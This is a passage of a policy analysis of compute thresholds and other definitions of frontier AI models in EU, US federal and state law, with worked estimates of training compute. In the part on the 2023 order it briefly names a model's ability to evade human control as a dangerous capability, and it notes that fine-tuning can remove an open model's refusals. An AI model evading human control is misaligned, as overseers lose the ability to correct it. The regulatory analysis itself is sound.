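The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would put the same 10^26 threshold into federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It is a stand-alone version of part of a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties in the same area, such as those in the California, New York and Illinois laws (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Because the bill and those three state laws all use 10^26, it would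 change developers' duties and who enforces them far more than which models count as frontier.

The bill has moved slowly. In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member, was pressing for a September committee session on the bill and for added language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

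The Senate has no agreed text. In September, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were drafting a bill that sources called the only one with a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Companies and advocacy groups saw the draft but the public did not, so it is unclear whether it uses a compute threshold. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have urged leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

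### Estimating a model's compute

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D is enough to place many models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross 10^26 with a model of the same size. Each token counts toward D every time the model trains on it, so training on the same text twice doubles D.

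Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which affects how to count N in the formula. Large parts of the network are split into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. A computer must store all the parameters, but the amount of arithmetic depends on the active ones, meaning those used for a given token, so N is the number of active parameters.

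DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold. Using the total by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, about six times the threshold. Regulators therefore cannot reliably estimate training compute from a headline parameter count unless the developer also publishes the active count.

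A second method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100 per cent partly because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the 405B model, with utilisation of roughly 40 per cent. Each chip can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision Meta mostly used. Multiplying chip time, speed and utilisation gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16 per cent above the first estimate. The two estimates rely on different records, so a large difference between them would be a good reason to ask the developer questions.

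The EU accepts either method. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers must record how they made the estimate, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size doesn't affect the legal status of most models, but a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 operations could have taken almost 1.2 × 10^25. Near the threshold, a model's legal status may therefore depend on the method its provider chose.

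### What goes into the total

The formula covers one training run, but the laws also count other compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the EU counts compute used for pretraining, generating synthetic data (training examples written by another model) and fine-tuning. The word "cumulative" in Article 51 supports this reading because it rules out counting only the largest run.

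In a hypothetical example, a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A different model, with 200 billion active parameters, generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, compared with six for training.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 |
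| Writing 1 trillion synthetic tokens | 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 10 billion | 0.006 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: 1 trillion tokens of attempted answers | 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.2 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: training on those attempts | 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 10.2 × 10^24 |

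The total is just over 10^25, but without the synthetic data it would be 9.8 × 10^24. Ordinary fine-tuning adds very little, while reinforcement learning adds almost a tenth to the pretraining figure. A developer who counted only pretraining would put this model in the wrong tier.

California's definition counts the computing used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It does not mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that the computing another model used to write text before training began does not count, because the text is an input to the run, like web pages. A court might disagree. The European wording leaves less room for this argument.

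The FRONTIER Act copies this formula but replaces "material" with "substantial". Elsewhere, the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Those changes can take almost no training compute. A second long pretraining run takes a great deal, but it is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, and it may not change deployment at all. Read literally, the bill might leave out such a run, which can hardly be the intention. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications and could use them to settle the question.

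Compute thresholds can also miss capable models made by distillation. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then trains a small one on its answers with 10^24 FLOP. The small model inherits much of the large one's ability, but none of these laws expressly adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total. The European rule counts the compute used to generate the answers, but this is usually a small amount. New York's earlier draft addressed the problem with a separate test for distilled models with a compute cost of at least $5 million. CSIS suggests that legislators dropped the test because it would miss small, powerful models produced by other techniques.

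Casper (2025) proposes a broader count that includes all the compute a project uses, and found only two earlier sets of public guidelines for this kind of accounting, one from the Frontier Model Forum and one in the EU's own drafts. Counting everything leaves developers fewer ways to move work outside the total. It would also raise the figure for a developer who ran many failed experiments, even if those experiments did not make the final model more capable.

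### When somebody else changes the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so the law has to specify who is responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, treat a company that modifies a model as a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than most companies use to train any model. The Commission therefore expects, in its *General FAQ*, that most fine-tuning will not create a new provider.

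If the company does not know the original model's training compute, fixed amounts apply, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. These are a third of the legal thresholds, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk tier and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

California's approach differs because SB 53 defines the model and the developer separately. A frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and adds 7 × 10^25 of its own. The finished model, at 1.1 × 10^26, is a frontier model. But the company used less than the 10^26 threshold, and the original developer never trained a frontier model. On the most natural reading, the model therefore has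 no frontier developer. A regulator could argue that the statute's definition of the threshold includes the original run, so that compute counts toward the company's total. In the EU, the same company would clearly be a provider, since it added far more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer is looser. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, but doesn't specify whether the entity must have used all of that compute itself. This gap is mostly theoretical for now because few companies could afford a modification of this size.

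### Image, video and biological models

The EU uses a second, lower threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act defines such models by their generality and gives no number. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. An earlier working paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission describes 10^23 as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. By the formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens, a very large dataset, to reach 10^23 FLOP, while one with 7 billion parameters would need about 2.4 trillion.

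So an image generator trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations is normally a general-purpose AI model in Europe, even if it cannot generate text. The Commission reasons that these kinds of output allow flexible content generation and so suit many distinct tasks. That is debatable for a model that only makes pictures, and the British government took the opposite view in 2023 when it excluded DALL·E 3 from frontier AI. The practical effect is modest, since the lower tier mainly brings duties on documentation and copyright. The compute threshold for the systemic-risk tier is a hundred times higher.

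The criterion also has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech produces text and may exceed 10^23 FLOP, but it lacks the generality the Act requires because it does only one job. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

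American law has no separate rule for image or video generators. The FRONTIER Act covers a model only if it is trained on a broad dataset, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Whether a video generator meets the second condition may depend on whether a court considers a great variety of videos to be general output. The question will matter only if a developer uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train a video generator.

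Biological models have lost the special treatment they had in 2023. Models trained on DNA or proteins can lead their field with far less compute than a chatbot needs, so the US order's general threshold would not have covered them. The Arc Institute released a DNA model called Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is some 22 times the order's biological threshold and about 1/45 of its general one.

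None of the laws that replaced the 2023 order has a separate compute threshold for biological models. Evo 2 was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and it generates DNA sequences, which the European criterion does not cover. The 2023 order would have required the developer of such a model to report it to the US government, but there is no comparable federal requirement now. Legislators may have thought that general models with broad scientific knowledge were more urgent, though the new definitions of catastrophic risk include help with biological weapons, which seems like a reason to keep the old threshold.

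### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the fullest case for the test. It argues that training compute correlates with models' capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. The paper concludes that compute is by far the best proposed metric for a first filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. It does not recommend using compute alone, because it considers compute an imperfect proxy for risk. The EU AI Act is close to this position, since *Recital 111* in its preamble calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold.

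California's SB 53 includes a similar list. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple it is to tell, and whether outsiders can check.

Compute does well on the first point because, unlike a benchmark result, it can be calculated before training. A developer has to reserve chips and choose the size of the model and its dataset first, and those choices determine C. The EU's notification deadline relies on this. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that a provider must notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before training has finished, since the provider allocates computing resources up front. SB 53 likewise covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

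The advantage shrinks as post-training grows. The hypothetical model in the table had used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of pretraining, and its developer might not have decided at the start how much reinforcement learning to do. If developers keep training a model for months after its first release, its legal status can change late, with no single event marking the change. A cautious developer could notify early, but one that wanted to avoid the rules would have some freedom to plan around them.

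The test is also simple to apply. Companies keep track of chip-hours because they pay for them, and converting these into FLOP takes a few multiplications, whereas a thorough test for dangerous capabilities takes specialists weeks. Small developers are also unlikely to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that much compute takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $140 million at an illustrative rent of two dollars an hour, so hardly any university or start-up could cross the threshold by accident.

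Outside checks work best on the hardware. The 2023 order also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster needs 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A building of that size is hard to hide, and its owner, chip supplier and electricity company all have records. These records can show that a company was able to train a frontier model, but an inspector would also need to know what the chips were doing to establish that it trained one, since the same cluster may be used mostly to answer customers' questions.

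Without access to such records, outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that the Californian test would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, which seems doubtful because the three models date from 2025 and the list includes none from Anthropic or Google, whose models have since been among the strongest in the world. A more likely explanation for the gaps is that developers now disclose too little for anyone to estimate training compute confidently. Regulators can demand the figures where the law lets them, but the public can't yet check which models are above the American threshold.

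## Where training compute and capability come apart

Even if regulators knew exactly how much compute went into training every model, a compute threshold would identify the most capable models only if more compute meant more capability. That is usually true among models of the same period and type. But developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute, and they can also copy abilities from a stronger model or spend compute on answering questions instead of on training. Training budgets also keep growing, so more models cross any fixed threshold over time.

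### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers find better designs, better data or better ways to train. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

For an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start, the result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly gain (r) | Compute needed after three years | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
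|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1.4 |

At the threefold rate, a little more than two years after a model just reaches the American threshold, a developer could match it with training compute below the European threshold.

A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a reasonable middle value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses combined benchmark scores and reports higher rates, but describes them as broadly consistent with earlier work.

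Algorithmic progress has been much less even than a single yearly rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions and could account for about 3,360-fold, or 2.3 times a year, at a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Most of that came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to transformers, which contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and text, the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues made in 2022, contributed 3.7, and all other improvements together contributed 2.6. A law that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage every year would therefore have set the wrong threshold in most years.

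The gains also depend on the size of the training run. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by present standards, the same paper finds that ten years of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might save a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. This is mildly reassuring for defenders of compute thresholds, because hobbyists and small laboratories get smaller gains than the headline rates. It is less reassuring near the legal thresholds, because a run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP is still almost 300 times larger than the one behind the 3,360-fold figure, so it is large enough to benefit from most of these methods.

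The price of using AI has fallen much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. That price fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for puzzles based on games.

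Cheaper chips and stronger competition lower the price of an answer without changing the number of operations it took to train the model, so these figures do not show that training compute fell 13-fold a year. Developers can even raise training compute to cut prices, by training a small model on far more text than usual so that it is cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the fall in price, which range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

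The timing of the price decline may matter more to a regulator than its average rate. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If that is right, a dangerous ability would be expensive to use for only a few months.

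### Distillation and reuse

A developer who starts from somebody else's model can skip much of the training that created its abilities. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, lists four ways to do this. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer digits, and pruning deletes parameters that contribute little. Sparse upcycling copies parts of an ordinary model to make the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, then trains the result further.

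All four probably differ in law, although the think tank treats them all as weaknesses of compute thresholds. A pruned or quantized model still contains parameters from the original, so a regulator can argue that the original training run counts toward its compute total. California's definition supports that argument because it includes both the original run and later modifications. A distilled model has new parameters and its own training run, so distillation is the real gap in the thresholds.

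The gap between a distilled model's training compute and its capability depends on how much ability survives distillation, and the evidence on that is mixed. Early imitations such as Alpaca turned out weaker than the models they copied. A student model also needs a teacher that already has the ability, so distillation is more likely to spread a dangerous capability than to create one. A regulator that has tested the teacher knows what to look for in the student, but it has no such warning if the teacher belongs to a company that the law does not reach.

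Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. Such a card might have 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a model with 30 billion parameters if quantization reduces it from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 4, and so from 60 gigabytes to 15. A developer would have to train a model of that size on 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and on 556 trillion to reach 10^26. Most models that fit on a home computer will therefore stay below both thresholds, however capable they are.

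The estimate of a one-year lag is based on exams and user ratings. The lag may be longer for tasks that require many correct steps in a row, such as breaking into a company's network, because small models have more chances to make a mistake.

### Inference compute

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the European threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary approach deals with inference. Yet a model often does better when it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. The paper offers no measurements for this hundredfold reduction, so it is best read as an illustration.

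Adding inference to the legal total would not solve the problem. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it reads or writes. In the cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models could use up to 100 million tokens, which would take a model of this size 2 × 10^19 operations. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 operations, or 300,000 times as many. Inference for one attack would therefore add almost nothing to the total, even though it may determine whether the attack succeeds. Inference for all users could exceed the training compute, but that figure would mostly reflect how much the model was used.

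Users will probably have much more inference compute available. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 (*Our latest work*) that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### GPT-5 and the small reasoning models

Until 2025, each new whole-number GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI has not published either figure, so the comparison is an outside estimate, but Epoch is fairly confident that GPT-4.5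 used more.

Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its rough example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. The saving varies by benchmark and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have been the more expensive model to develop.

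GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's capabilities index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. An earlier Epoch list put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but by May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch counted it among the models above 10^26. If the later figure is right, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover GPT-4.5 and could miss the higher-scoring GPT-5.

OpenAI's small reasoning models provide more examples. The table below combines compute estimates from Epoch AI's earlier list with capability scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. On the paper's scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year.

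| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| o1-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 2.16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 2.26 |
| o3-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 2.29 |
| o4-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 2.47 |

All three small models outscored GPT-4.5. The best of them, o4-mini, led it by 0.38 points, equivalent to about eight months of progress at the frontier. If the estimates are right, o4-mini fell below even the European threshold, while Claude Opus 4, which scored lower, exceeded the American one.

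This comparison calls for caution because Epoch infers the small models' training compute from their size, and the scores come from runs in which the models reasoned at length. But a regulator who ranked these six models by training compute would put the strongest one near the bottom.

Part of this mismatch may be temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at one per cent of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months. Further increases would then noticeably raise total training compute, which is why Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more of it than GPT-4.5. Existing laws include post-training in that total. The problem with inference would remain, because inference does not add to training compute.

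### How many models are above the lines

Epoch's list, which ends around the middle of 2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch could not rule out that 22 others also reached that level. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. The list includes three video generators (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) but no image generators or biological models.

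These counts are uncertain. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For several others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, using the relation between the two in models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP but had used only 1.0 × 10^24. Because these estimates assume that compute predicts performance, they can't serve as evidence that it does.

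Some models on the list are no longer especially capable. GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it above the European threshold, but its original version scores about 40 points below GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index. The list also includes Inflection-2, whose developer reported training compute of exactly 10^25 FLOP.

The number of such models will probably grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected it in three steps. Epoch first estimated the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment, hardware prices and the length of the run. It then spread other models below that maximum in the same pattern as in the past, adjusted for how many developers stay close to the leader. Finally, it estimated how many notable models would appear each year, drew that number at random from the distribution and counted those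 above each threshold. Three scenarios gave very different results:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest training run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
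| Total above 10^26 FLOP, 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts between 103 and 306 foundation models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

A regulator could face more models than Epoch projects. Epoch counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as a single model. It also leaves out models that are not notable for their performance, cost, use or influence. This changes the count little near the frontier but a lot at lower levels of training compute. When Epoch made the projection, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable.

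Epoch projected a median of ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, but in May 2026 it was tracking only three. Secrecy may explain some of the shortfall. The shift to post-training may explain more of it, since most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The median figure of 30 by January 2027 now looks too high for models whose compute is publicly known, but it could still be right once models with undisclosed compute are included.

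### Two errors in opposite directions

The table below compares Epoch's median projection with the compute needed for an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025, assuming efficiency triples every year.

| Start of year | Models above 10^26 FLOP (median projection) | Compute needed for the same ability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 30 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2030 | over 200 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

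Each year the law covers more models, and the models it misses become more capable. At the illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 2030 version of the training run would cost about $0.6 million, compared with $140 million for the original, so a university department could afford it. In 2030, more than 200 models would be above the legal threshold, many of them unremarkable by then.

When a law covers harmless models, their developers have to pay for audits and reports, which the Center for Data Innovation calls a "compliance tax". The cost depends on how heavy the duties are and whether the law also has a revenue test that exempts small companies. If the law misses a dangerous model, the mistake has no effect until the model, which nobody examined, causes harm.

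Raising a compute threshold excludes more models that are no longer among the most capable, but it can also miss stronger models trained with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. That would remove GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B from the upper tier, but a newer developer could also stay below the threshold while using 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model much better than either.

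Lawmakers may want a compute threshold to mark a fixed level of ability or to pick out the few largest training runs, but a threshold that never changes does neither for long. To keep marking the same level of ability, they have to lower it as training becomes more efficient, by a factor of 27 over three years if efficiency triples each year. To keep picking out the largest runs, they have to raise it as those runs grow, by a factor of 97 over the same period at the 4.6-fold annual growth in Epoch's median scenario. Two regulators who both started at 10^26 FLOP, one with each aim, would end up with thresholds of 3.7 × 10^24 and 9.7 × 10^27, about 2,600 times apart.

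### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. It argues that other evidence should then determine what the developer has to do.

Catching too many models is a minor problem for a compute filter, because a closer review can clear the ordinary ones, and 30 or even 200 reviews a year are manageable if most are short. Missing a capable model is more serious, because nobody reviews the models that the filter lets through. On Epoch's estimates, a filter at 10^25 FLOP would have missed o4-mini, which was more capable than several of the models it would have caught.

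Heim and Koessler could reply that o4-mini came from OpenAI, whose other models were above the compute threshold. Better algorithms help large developers too, so the first model with a new ability will probably still come from a company with a lot of compute. GPT-5 fits that pattern, since its developer had a multi-billion-dollar research budget. This reply works only if the law applies closer scrutiny to all of such a company's models, including those below the threshold.

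No DeepSeek model is among the 33 on Epoch's list, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the compute set by the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Post-training then turned it into DeepSeek-R1, a gain equal to about half a year of progress at the frontier. A filter at that threshold would have given European regulators no reason to look at DeepSeek.

Sara Hooker raised a more fundamental objection, also in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, Hooker considers compute thresholds shortsighted because they leave out what happens after training and depend on a stable relation between compute and capability. Hooker also doubts that more compute always goes with more risk. The first reasoning models came out shortly afterwards and have strengthened the argument considerably. GPT-5 and o4-mini, for example, each probably took less training compute than a weaker model.

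Newer evidence suggests that compute is still a fair guide to capability among models of the same type and period. Epoch could infer the compute of conventional models from their scores to within a factor of about two on average, which is close enough to tell a 10^24 model from a 10^26 one. Epoch did not try this with reasoning models because it thought their heavy use of inference might change the relation. Compute is a poor guide across model types or over several years, and a permanent legal threshold relies on it in both cases.

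For a first filter, this favours a lower compute threshold with lighter duties. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-V3, and it would cover a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a home computer and was trained on 10 trillion tokens (1.8 × 10^24 FLOP). It would also cover many harmless models. It would be reasonable to ask their developers for a compute figure and a few test results, but not for a full safety framework and an outside audit.

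## Definitions by measured capability, risk or unfamiliarity

Training compute is only a preliminary indicator of which models deserve closer examination. Lawmakers who want to define the category by the models themselves must specify which property qualifies a model. Existing and proposed definitions use high general ability, skill at dangerous tasks, or a lack of knowledge about what the model can do.

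### Dangerous tasks in the 2023 order

President Biden's order of October 2023 set an interim compute threshold but defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by performance. The model had to show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance" at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction, enabling cyberattacks or evading human control.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the order's definition as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold, because a model must be good at dangerous tasks to qualify. The order named kinds of danger but set no minimum likelihood or size of harm.

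The words about easy modification cover abilities that a developer has hidden. Suppose a model can write working attack code but refuses 99 requests out of 100. Such refusals did not matter under the order, which makes sense for an open-weight model because users can often remove its safeguards with a little fine-tuning. But the order did not define "easily". An afternoon of fine-tuning surely counts, while a million-dollar reinforcement learning run may not.

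The order also set no minimum score for "high levels of performance". It left such details to the Department of Commerce, which had not replaced the interim compute threshold when the order was revoked, so the capability definition was never used to determine which developers had to report.

### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The upper tier of the EU's AI Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities" and models that the Commission designates as equivalent. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. This test compares models with one another, but the Act does not name a benchmark or a score. In practice, classification depends mostly on the presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities.

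The presumption covers far more models than the definition does. Read strictly, the definition covers only the few models that match the most advanced ones at a given time, but more than 30 models had reached the presumption's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. They include the original GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models.

A provider can contest such a model's place in the tier. Under *Article 52*, it may submit arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Orrick explains that the burden of proof is on the provider. If the arguments are too weak, the European Commission must reject them and the model stays in the tier.

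What the provider has to prove is less clear. GPT-4's provider could argue that the model no longer matches the best ones, or that it is harmless regardless of its capabilities. The wording of Article 52 fits the second argument better, because it concerns whether a model that meets the capability condition poses a risk. According to Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines, however, the provider must rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities, which fits the first. A careful provider would therefore make both arguments.

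Designation works in the other direction, for models that the compute threshold misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Prighter's *Annex XIII* sets out criteria it must take into account, and there are seven in all:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training;
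- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the 2024 text presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex gives these criteria no weights and most of them no minimum, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. For example, it would have had a reasonable case for designating DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored close to the best models of its time, even though the model it was built on took about a third of the threshold compute. The last two criteria measure popularity, so a widely used model of middling ability could also qualify. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* defends this kind of criterion on the grounds that some models may cause harm in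 proportion to their number of users.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the upper tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Two versions of California's SB 1047

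California's legislature tried both extending and narrowing a compute threshold in successive versions of the same bill. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024 on common general benchmarks. The second clause was meant to keep the law from becoming obsolete as algorithmic efficiency improved. If efficiency triples every year, a model needs about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 2026 to match a 10^26 model of 2024, so the bill's effective threshold would by now be almost as low as the European one.

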